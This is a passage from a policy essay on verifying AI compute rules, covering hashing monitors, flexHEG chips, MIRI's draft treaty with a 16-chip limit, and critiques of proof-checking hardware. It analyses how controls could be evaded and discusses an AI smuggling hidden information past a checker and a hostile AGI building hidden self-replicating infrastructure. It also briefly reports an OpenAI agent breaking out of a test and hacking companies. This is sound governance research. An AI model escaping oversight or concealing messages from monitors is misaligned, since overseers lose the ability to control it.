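- Devices on the cables compute hashes of the traffic and send these to the inspectors.
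- The operator keeps the original data.
- Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a jointly trusted site.
- Computers at that site confirm that the data fits the hashes, rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules. The inspectors see only the results.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for the second step. It would sit at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Passive splitters in the optical fibres let both sides observe the hashes, so the operator can confirm that no other information reaches the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. The design is meant for sites with around 100,000 accelerators or more.

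Random sampling keeps the amount of checking manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in a thousand, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance, regardless of the total number of records. If only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a large hidden project, which would leave many false records, but it is likely to miss a rare event.

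Another difficulty is that an honest rerun of AI work may not match the original exactly, because different chips and software round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a way for customers to audit the AI companies they pay, therefore uses two tests. The hashes of the recorded data must match exactly, but the recomputed numbers need only be close, with a relative error of at most a threshold that depends on the precision of the arithmetic. If x is the recorded list of numbers and y the recomputed one, the second test is ‖x − y‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ τ, where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector and τ is the threshold.

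In theory, a purely mathematical method, the zero-knowledge proof, could replace the trusted site. It lets an operator prove that a computation followed a rule without revealing anything else about the computation. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, which is one reason so many of the proposals rely on hardware.

All this monitoring checks a declared workload, and it can also support a limit on the amount of computing. It can't show that a program is safe in every possible situation, because the trusted site tests only the samples it receives against whatever rules the parties have written. Cankaya and colleagues' device also doesn't stop an undeclared job from running inside the data centre, though it makes the results hard to get out unnoticed. It doesn't cover undeclared sites, so intelligence agencies, whistleblowers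 and inspectors have to find those.

Guards and inspections would be essential even at declared sites. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and work with existing AI hardware. The paper treats physical security as a prerequisite because someone has to make sure the equipment is installed and wired correctly.

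### How soon such checks could work

A large group led from Oxford has made the most optimistic detailed forecast. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. The group deliberately made the problem hard by assuming, among other things, that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.

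Harack and colleagues describe two possible systems. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that keeps data private while a job runs and lets outsiders confirm which software is running. The other uses new devices on the network, much like the hashing equipment. Both need a neutral data centre that rival states build, maintain and secure together, where neither can see the other's data.

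They expect equipment outside the chip to arrive much sooner than new features inside it. A focused effort might design, build and install external devices in as little as several months, since these can use older and simpler manufacturing processes that both sides can inspect. A new on-chip feature would need cooperation from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would then take several years to become a meaningful share of all AI computing. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, which makes it hard to prove to a rival that the feature has no hidden purpose.

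The forecast applies to data centres. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI in mobile devices to be very hard to verify where the use is sensitive, especially in weapons. Consumer GPUs are another gap because the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement would have to regulate these GPUs too, have manufacturers limit their usefulness for AI, or accept that much AI work would go unsupervised.

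"Within a few years" is an engineering judgement, and it depends on a political commitment that did not exist in 2025. Baker and colleagues reached a compatible but more guarded conclusion in the same month. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they had identified, but noted that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They also expected that the technical checks could still be circumvented until research advanced considerably.

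### Prototypes in 2026

The hardware is still at an early stage. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a flexHEG proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, the same month flexHEG projects received about $4 million. One of the two funders was Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

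Other groups are working on individual parts. According to a recruitment notice by Jonathan H, the company TamperSec is developing enclosures that protect AI hardware against physical modification. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas covered disabling a GPU in response to tampering and cited flexHEG as a use for this technique.

Confidential computing is further along because companies already want it to protect their data. At the start of 2026 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. VentureBeat reported that it was the first system to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, including the links between its chips. This could make Harack and colleagues' first system easier to build, but Nvidia's rack does not include the neutral data centre or any agreed rules to check.

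Cankaya and colleagues' hashing device was still a specification in June 2026, though they thought a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration version in a few months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) found in April that most hardware could not yet be fully governed through the chip itself, although existing features could already help protect model weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's new *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile late in 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems after that. A state that wanted to verify an AI agreement at the end of 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, chip records and intelligence.

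### A draft treaty with a limit of sixteen chips

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think the only feasible way to do this for now, short of destroying the chips, is to gather them in monitored places.

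The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100. It applies to any set of connected or co-located AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this limit. The main terms are:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.
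- Within the same period, it must submit a register with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.
- It must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval.
- Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.
- Chip factories may make AI chips only if monitors can track them from production to installation.

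The hardware could remain privately owned. A large data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The treaty also limits how much computing a training run may use:

| Computing used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOPs | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs | Advance report, approved methods, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
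| Above 10²⁴ FLOPs | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the prohibition begins at 10²³ FLOPs.

The 16-chip limit is meant to work together with these thresholds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that in practice, so sixteen of them would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. At that rate, it takes a little over seven days to reach 10²² FLOPs and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group could therefore do small training runs quite easily, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

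Scher and colleagues also had practical reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think inspectors and intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that enforcing a limit of 16 would be a challenge, and they describe all the numbers in the draft as guesses that need more study.

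This limit covers much more than the phrase "largest AI sites" suggests. Baker and colleagues studied the use of thousands of chips, and Petrie's off-switch is for 10,000 or more. Scher and colleagues set their limit hundreds of times lower because they worry about the absolute number of unsupervised chips. For the same reason, they reject plans that would monitor only newly made chips. New chips may soon provide most of the world's computing power, but the old ones will still be as capable as before.

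The treaty checks the amount of computing and, for medium-sized training runs, the declared code and data. It leaves small clusters alone and lets people keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOPs and had published the weights of many of them, so Scher and colleagues thought it was too late to prevent their use. They warn that if someone trains a system that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments will have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. Supervision with these gaps may or may not be enough, and states may not accept it.

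Progress in algorithms would also weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and would not want governments to try.

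Their answer is to restrict research as well as chips. The treaty would ban work that makes general AI more capable or its training more efficient, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

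## The case against the plan

Every scheme for supervising large AI sites needs inspectors. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped instead to enforce the rules automatically, with machines that physically cannot run unproven code. Some critics doubt that anyone could tell a genuine machine of this kind from a faulty one. Others object more to what would happen if the plan worked.

### Whether the machine matches its proof

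A proof applies to a mathematical description of a machine. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) asked how anyone could know that a physical machine fits its description.

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make certain sequences. A proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid, but the laboratory also needs to know that the wires and transistors match the design, that the factory made no mistakes, and that nobody added a hidden way in. Dickson thinks a perfectly accurate inspection may be impossible in practice. Even a good one would probably require the full design and permission to take the machine apart, and that access creates new security risks. Customers who use an AI system over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

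Dickson's example of what verification achieves today is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer that ran the program. Dickson concluded that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive, continuous inspection to back it up, and he doubted that leading AI companies would agree to such inspection.

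Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device, using hardware such as flexHEG. The device would sign a statement about the program it is running, and a customer anywhere could check the signature. It would sign with a secret key that it erases if anyone opens the enclosure. Ammann accepted that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEG devices as conceptual.

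Her reply solves the problem of the distant customer, but a badly made device with a genuine key would produce equally valid signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes supervising the factories. Manufacturing equipment could be locked to one approved design, and each bloc of countries would keep staff on site. Testers would extensively check about one in a thousand finished devices and photograph the circuits of some of these in detail to compare them with the design.

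If testers always recognise an altered device, the chance that they catch at least one of n altered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a thousand devices this is 63%, but for ten it is only 1%. The sampling is therefore useful against someone who wants to fill a secret data centre with altered chips. It offers little protection against the theft of a powerful model, because one compromised device may be enough to extract it, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

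Rival countries could also each supply a processor for the same device. Both processors would do all the same work, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one would be useless unless the other shared it. The countries would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

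Tegmark and Omohundro want mathematics to cover the physical device too. They want formal models of tamper detection and limits on the error from treating a physical object as a computation, so that a proof about the model would apply to the real device within a known margin. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a self-destruct mechanism gives attackers a way to disable machines.

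Secure chips have so far done badly against attackers with physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes an attack that defeated the latest protections from three chipmakers. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD do not count such attacks among the threats their products address.

Aarne and Petrie also think physical defences are harder to verify formally than software, and they expect some inspections to remain necessary. Dickson's conclusion therefore largely stands. The objection is most damaging to universal replacement, because guards and inspectors can watch a limited number of data centres but not every home and office where an owner could open up a computer.

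### Verified tools and general AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains a Python testing tool that about a million developers use. He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a varied research effort, but he thinks its advocates promise too much. He argues that the weights of large models are far too complicated to reason about. He also questions the use of world models, because someone still has to show that the model fits the world, so he thinks the proof only moves the problem to that step. He would rather researchers identify specific dangers and study them directly.

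Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least has them written down for others to examine. She would also add a monitor that compares what happens with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup system if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", since the proof protects people only while the model is right, but it isn't a reason to leave out the monitor.

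He was particularly scornful of the DNA machine in the 2023 plan. Proving that a sequence is safe for humans, he said, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that he and Tegmark had never proposed proving sequences safe. He said a biosafety board could draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

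A list of approved sequences is much easier to specify than safety. But the board's judgement that a sequence is safe is not a proof, and researchers have to wait for approval of new sequences. The reply also claims less than Tegmark and Omohundro did in 2023, when they described AI that would produce only biochemical designs "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but objects to offering it as a substitute for making general AI safe. One reason is that he does not expect explicitly written software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would keep using learned systems for those tasks and would still have to deal with the risks.

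Tegmark and Omohundro argued that neural networks succeed because they learn well, and that they have no special advantage once trained. If researchers could extract the algorithm a network had learned, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. It is far from certain that they could do this for today's biggest networks. A universal hardware rule would also prevent rivals from running the network. But if verified software turned out to be weaker, everyone who obeyed the rule would be worse off, and anyone who evaded it would gain an advantage.

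Hatfield-Dodds's other reason is that "tool AI", which answers questions but does not act, is unlikely to stay that way. Somebody will turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. Omohundro's answer is to put a gatekeeper in front of each dangerous device. The user could still write the loop, but every command would need a proof before the device executed it. This works only for devices that have gatekeepers, and only against harms that the specification covers.

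Ammann discusses the related worry that a clever AI could hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check. She proposes requiring a second proof, which shows that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can communicate at most one bit of information. If there are m acceptable answers, the choice between them can carry log₂ m bits, or about 20 bits for a million answers. Where a unique answer is impractical, she would limit the number of bits instead. Computer code is a difficult case because countless different programs can do the same job.

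Another commenter on her essay asked how much economically valuable work people could do with AI if they used it only for tasks with proofs of this kind. If they could do only a little, verified tools cannot replace general AI, though they may still be worth having.

### Computers that run everything except unwanted programs

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, Cory Doctorow argued that lawmakers misunderstand computers when they treat programs as removable features, like the hands-free phone in a car. He thinks computers are more like wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers.

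Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. A restricted device is usually a complete computer with added software that stops its owner from running certain programs. The owner has every reason to remove this software, so the company selling the device has to hide or protect it, and he called the result spyware. His main evidence was copy protection. Experts kept finding ways around it, then packaged their methods for people without their skills. In *Dead canary in the coalmine*, he went further and called the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature".

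Doctorow calls it impossible to build a computer that runs every program except the bad ones. Such a computer would have to recognise every bad program, which undecidability rules out for most interesting rules. A computer that runs only proven code avoids this problem because it only has to check proofs, but it also refuses safe programs for which nobody has supplied a proof.

The size of that loss depends on the rule. An interpreter is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions. Suppose the rule restricts only which memory a program may use, and somebody proves that the interpreter stays within its own memory whatever program it reads. Once the machine accepts the interpreter, its owner can use it to run any program that fits in that memory, without another proof. These programs run more slowly, but the computer is still general-purpose.

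Suppose the rule forbids any program that helps someone build a weapon. Nobody could prove that an ordinary interpreter obeys this rule, because a user might give it a program that breaks the rule. The machine would therefore have to refuse the interpreter, along with web browsers that run code from websites and spreadsheets that let users write small programs. It might accept versions that require a proof for each new piece of code, but then people could not simply write a program and try it out.

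Doctorow's argument shows that an ambitious safety rule would leave the owner with a collection of approved programs instead of a general-purpose computer. It does not show that proof-checking hardware is impossible.

Some rules cannot work at all, because the harm depends on what people do with the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a search for security flaws, where the chip cannot detect whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule based only on the computation has to allow both or forbid both. Aarne and Petrie concede that rules enforced entirely on the chip may not be feasible for some time.

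### Who controls the rules

Doctorow also worried about who would control restricted computers. He reported human rights activists' fears that repressive governments would refuse to sign operating systems that lacked surveillance features. Proof checking removes this power, since a valid proof needs nobody's signature. But a government that wrote the specification could demand surveillance directly, because a rule that every messaging program must send a copy of each message to a given address is far easier to formalise than a rule that no program may help build a weapon.

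Owners would lose the final say over what their machines run, even if they wrote the program themselves. A change in the rules could also block a program they have relied on for years.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect society to agree on the safety standards, and their meta-contracts could require a vote before anyone changes a rule. The flexHEG proposal leaves more options open. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says the power to set and update rules could belong to anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states. The paper admits that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse".

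The main safeguard is to divide power among states. Aarne and Petrie would require several states to approve any new rule, so that no government could use the system for its own political ends. They suggest that an operating licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so somebody's chips could be switched off only if all of those states refused to license them. This protects dissidents and unpopular companies, but it also lets a single state keep a dangerous project running.

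Some approved uses, such as running a model that has passed safety checks, could also stay permitted forever. Ideally the system would block certain abusive rules in advance, but this may not be technically feasible.

Aarne and Petrie describe a danger specific to divided control, in which a state secretly finds a way to bypass the rules on a very large number of chips. If rule changes need that state's signature, it can block them and become the only state the rules do not bind. They think this possibility alone might stop important states from joining.

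The 2023 plan conflicts with two of their other safeguards. They would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips and keep it off personal communication devices, but the plan would reach personal devices if "sufficiently powerful" machines include good home computers. They also point out that a system which only verifies what chips have done gives governments no new way to restrict people, whereas proof-checking hardware restricts people by design.

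NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has publicly opposed even simpler controls. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejected proposals for built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. The company called kill switches a gift to hackers and "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

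Nvidia had commercial reasons to say this. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors. Nvidia's criticism also applies more directly to remote shutdown than to proof checking, which can be done openly, entirely inside the chip, and with no way for outsiders to send commands.

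The warning about permanent flaws is harder to answer. If the checker and its rules are fixed in the circuit, nobody can correct a mistake without replacing the chip. Allowing updates would solve this, but it would give whoever approves them power over every machine and give attackers an obvious target. Requiring several states to sign each update makes abuse harder, but it may also delay an urgent repair.

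### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures, which would make such sweeping controls unnecessary. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means making harm less likely when something goes wrong and limiting any that occurs.

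Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The 2023 plan would still let anyone own a powerful computer, so it is not exactly nonproliferation. But it would move decisions from users to whoever sets a global standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to that kind of centralisation too.

One practical objection is that restrictions would have to keep getting harsher to have the same effect, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. MIRI saw the same problem with the sixteen-chip limit in its draft treaty, and responded by proposing to restrict research as well.

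Another argument is that central control creates single points of failure. If many products rely on the same AI model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A worldwide standard for proof-checking hardware would have the same weakness. Manufacturers could guard against a bug in one checker by using several independently written ones, as Metamath's users do, but all of them would still enforce any mistake in the specification.

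Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to justify such restrictions, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Someone who accepts this will not be persuaded that a 10% risk of extinction justifies spending $50 trillion on new hardware. But governments still have to decide what to do, and leaving computers as they are is also a gamble on an unknown risk. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions about AI behind them were wrong.

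Some of their own proposals fail this test. They acknowledge that some measures, such as encouraging the release of open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it might discover its mistake too late. The OpenAI agent that broke out of a test and hacked several companies in 2026 is also a reason to doubt that people will always keep control, although resilience includes learning from such incidents.

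The deepest disagreement is about whether society could recover from the first major failure. A society can recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic and prepare better for the next one, but it cannot recover from extinction. People who think the first major failure could cause extinction therefore have a reason, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not share, to accept heavy restrictions.

Both sides could still support verified software for power grids and water supplies, which would not require anyone to give up a general-purpose computer.

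## Whether the guarantee survives if some computers are left out

Verified software protects a power grid no matter what computers other people use. A processor that runs only proven code protects the rest of the world less, because anyone whose program it rejects can look for a processor that doesn't check for proofs. The value of the 2023 plan therefore depends on how many processors without this check remain and who has them.

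### From a covered machine to a safe world

Tegmark and Omohundro write that malicious users could not make an open-source AGI do harm that violates the specifications of "the hardware it must run on". This assumes that the users have no other hardware. Without that assumption, the guarantee is only that every program running on a machine that checks proofs satisfies that machine's specifications.

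It takes four premises to get from there to the conclusion that no AI causes a catastrophe:

1. Every existing machine, or group of machines, able to run a catastrophic AI is covered.
2. Nobody builds new machines of this kind outside the system.
3. The trusted base is correct, so a covered machine never runs a program that breaks the rule.
4. The rule is strict enough that programs obeying it cannot cause a catastrophe, even in combination.

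Suppose all four premises are true and an AI still causes a catastrophe. The AI must have run on hardware able to run it. That hardware, old or new, was covered, so the program obeyed the rule. But programs that obey the rule cannot cause a catastrophe, which is a contradiction. The argument is valid, but it needs all four premises.

Mathematics can help a lot in establishing the third premise and somewhat with the fourth, but very little with the first two, which are claims about what exists in every warehouse, laboratory and basement on Earth. A proof checker cannot find a chip that nobody declared. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that hardware needs proofs as well as software, and quote a lock-picking expert's remark that "Security is only as good as its weakest link". The remark applies equally to the list of machines, which is a weak link if it is incomplete.

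The words "in combination" matter because a checker examines programs one at a time. One program might map the weaknesses of a power grid so that its owner can repair them, while another sends large amounts of network traffic to test a server. Each could satisfy a reasonable rule, yet together they could black out a city. To prevent that, the rule would have to forbid one of them or cover how they might interact.

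Tegmark and Omohundro say that an organisation wanting to be sure its own AGI never lies or escapes should never run a version without a proof that it won't. The guarantee about that organisation's system holds even if nobody else adopts the policy, but it offers no protection from other people's systems.

### Guarding the target and guarding the processor

The theorem about a verified launch control for nuclear missiles would be roughly that the missile does not launch without a valid order, whatever an attacker in a stated class does. This would hold wherever the attacker's computer is and whether or not it checks proofs. The theorem about a proof-checking GPU is that every program this GPU runs obeys the rule, so it does not apply to any other GPU.

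The guarantee has to specify which class of attackers it covers. Omohundro made this point in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, an essay he published with Ben Goldhaber in August 2024. For the most critical infrastructure, he would choose the widest possible class, every agent that obeys the laws of physics.

Guarding a target also requires a much smaller description of the world. A proof about a launch control has to describe only the control and what an attacker can do to it, while a proof that a program will harm nothing has to describe everything the program might affect. A commenter on Dickson's essay gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the proof would need a model of the server, including the bug, and of every other system the program could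 reach.

But guards on targets have a coverage problem too. A guard on one DNA machine is of little use if the customer can buy an older machine without one. Nuclear weapons are easier to cover because there are few of them and their owners know where they are.

The six barriers to the terrorist plot in the 2023 paper are less independent than they look, because one gap among the processors can remove three of them. If the group gets hold of an uncovered cluster large enough for its AGI, neither the design software nor the data centre will block it, since both blocks depended on the processor. The rule for chip factories no longer matters either, because the group already has its chips. That leaves the guards on the DNA machine, the drones and the propaganda accounts. If the group can also find an unguarded DNA machine and release the virus by hand, it doesn't need drones or propaganda for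 the attack to succeed.

For some threats, guarding the target could be enough. For others there is no target that anybody could guard in advance:

| Threat | Could guards on targets stop it? | Does it require control of all dangerous compute? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks into a nuclear launch system | Yes, if the proof covers the whole system | No |
| An AI orders a dangerous sequence from a DNA machine | Yes, if every capable machine has a guard | No |
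| An AI steals the weights of another model | Yes, if every copy is behind a guard | No |
| An AI deceives, bribes or blackmails people | Only where a guard can block what those people do next | Yes |
| An AI gives expert help to someone using ordinary tools | No | Yes |
| An AI invents a weapon nobody foresaw | No, because nobody knows what to guard | Yes |
| An AI builds its own factories and computers | No | Yes |

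Scher and colleagues give several reasons to take the lower rows seriously. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, make attacks cheap and defence impractical. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers may get there first, and a defence has to be in place before the attack it is meant to stop. Engineers might one day harden all critical computer systems, for example, but AI able to attack those systems will probably exist before they finish. A superintelligence might also develop new technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. In the judgement of Scher and colleagues, which is not based on measurement, it is overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against.

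It is also unclear how soon good guards will exist. One project in Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took the bet, but later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started. A lack of interest in locks is weak evidence about what is possible, but a lock should be far simpler to prove secure than a laboratory.

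Hatfield-Dodds's broader objection in that discussion was that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. He challenged readers to write a safety specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis. A specification strict enough to prevent every attack may also block research on how to prevent attacks.

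### An AI that builds its own infrastructure

In a 2024 forum discussion, a commenter told Omohundro that protecting society's infrastructure could be only a partial solution, because a hostile AGI could act outside it. The commenter said that if they were the AGI, they would set up somewhere hidden, underground or off the planet, and have self-replicating machines make whatever they needed. They said this would require decent robots to start with, and they thought robotics was speeding up alongside AI.

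Omohundro agreed that an AGI hiding itself could be a huge problem. He said he had designs for an end state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but they required all AIs to operate under "a single proven infrastructure". He thought the risk was highest before that state was reached. He hoped that sensors with provable limits on what they reveal might help countries agree to look for hidden AIs, but said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

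Omohundro accepts in his answer that the guarantee holds only if the system covers every computer and no new machines are built outside it. In other comments, he included factories as well as data centres in the proven infrastructure of his end state. The 2023 paper also lists unauthorised creation of GPUs and self-replication of rogue systems among the things that physical security must prevent.

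The commenter's scenario is much less plausible once coverage is complete. An AI needs a computer to run on before it can build a hidden factory, so it could never start if every machine able to run it were covered and the rule forbade making uncovered computers. People could still try without the AI's help, but they would be slow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to develop superintelligence. A world that kept its chip factories would have less warning and would have to guard them effectively.

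The scenario is harder to dismiss before coverage is complete. An AI on an uncovered machine could begin building a hidden base, and equipping the remaining known computers with proof checkers would not stop work at a site nobody knew of. The plan must therefore cover all dangerous compute before anyone runs an AI capable of establishing one. Guards on targets would also be incomplete during those years. Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems, never designed for verification, are open to attack.

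### How complete coverage has to be

A percentage can be misleading about how much dangerous hardware remains. Suppose the world has 20 million AI accelerators, an assumed round number, and 99% of them run only proven code. The other 200,000 can run any code. That is enough for 20 dangerous AIs if each needs 10,000 chips, or 2,000 if each needs 100.

In general, if there are N chips and the coverage is c, then N(1 − c) chips are uncovered. If one dangerous system needs T chips, the uncovered ones are too few for even one system when

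c > 1 − T/N.

With 20 million chips, this gives:

| Chips one dangerous system needs | Systems possible at 99% coverage | Coverage that leaves too few chips for one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | Above 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 200 | Above 99.995% |
| 100 | 2,000 | Above 99.9995% |
| 16 | 12,500 | Above 99.99992% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 100% |

So the required coverage depends heavily on T, which nobody knows and which changes over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, T would fall from 10,000 to 100 in a little over four years, and the required coverage would rise from 99.95% to 99.9995%, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

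Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2. If a dangerous system required 10,000 chips, a similar discovery would reduce that to about 1,400. A world with 5,000 uncovered chips, previously too few for one such system, would then have enough for three, and the authorities might not learn of the discovery until somebody had used it.

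T also depends on what the chips are for. Fewer chips can often do the same training over a longer time. A job that takes 10,000 chips 100 days could in principle run on 2,000 chips in 500 days, if the model fits in their memory. Having fewer than T chips may therefore delay training for a long time rather than prevent it. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it, so if one uncovered site trains a dangerous model and its weights leak, T drops to the number needed to run a copy.

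Adding new chips that check proofs does not reduce the number of old chips that don't. Suppose all 20 million accelerators are uncovered, and manufacturers then add 180 million that check proofs. Coverage would rise from zero to 90%, but the uncovered chips would still be enough for 2,000 dangerous systems of 10,000 chips each. If manufacturers added 1.98 billion chips instead, coverage would reach 99%, and the same 2,000 systems would still be possible. The danger therefore depends on the absolute number of uncovered chips. Scher and colleagues make the same argument about unmonitored chips.

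The last uncovered chips will not be a random sample. Some will have been forgotten in cupboards, but others will belong to people who worked hard to keep them. A government that hides 10,000 chips in one building is a greater danger than 10,000 hobbyists with one each, although both cases leave the same percentage of chips uncovered.

### Pooling scattered chips

The difference between the government and the hobbyists depends on whether scattered chips can work together. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10,000 of the 200,000 uncovered chips in the earlier example. If every chip has a different owner and chips can work together only inside one building, no one can build a dangerous system. If someone can gather the chips in one place, they could form 20 such systems. If the owners can link them over the internet at half the usual efficiency, they could form 10.

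Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from simulations that developers could combine small, separate sites for large training runs with some loss of efficiency, and that chip tracking was among the most effective countermeasures. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that no training method was yet fully decentralised, because a server or organisation still coordinated the work. A network without a coordinator could keep running when individual chips dropped out and, according to the paper, would probably be much harder to oversee.

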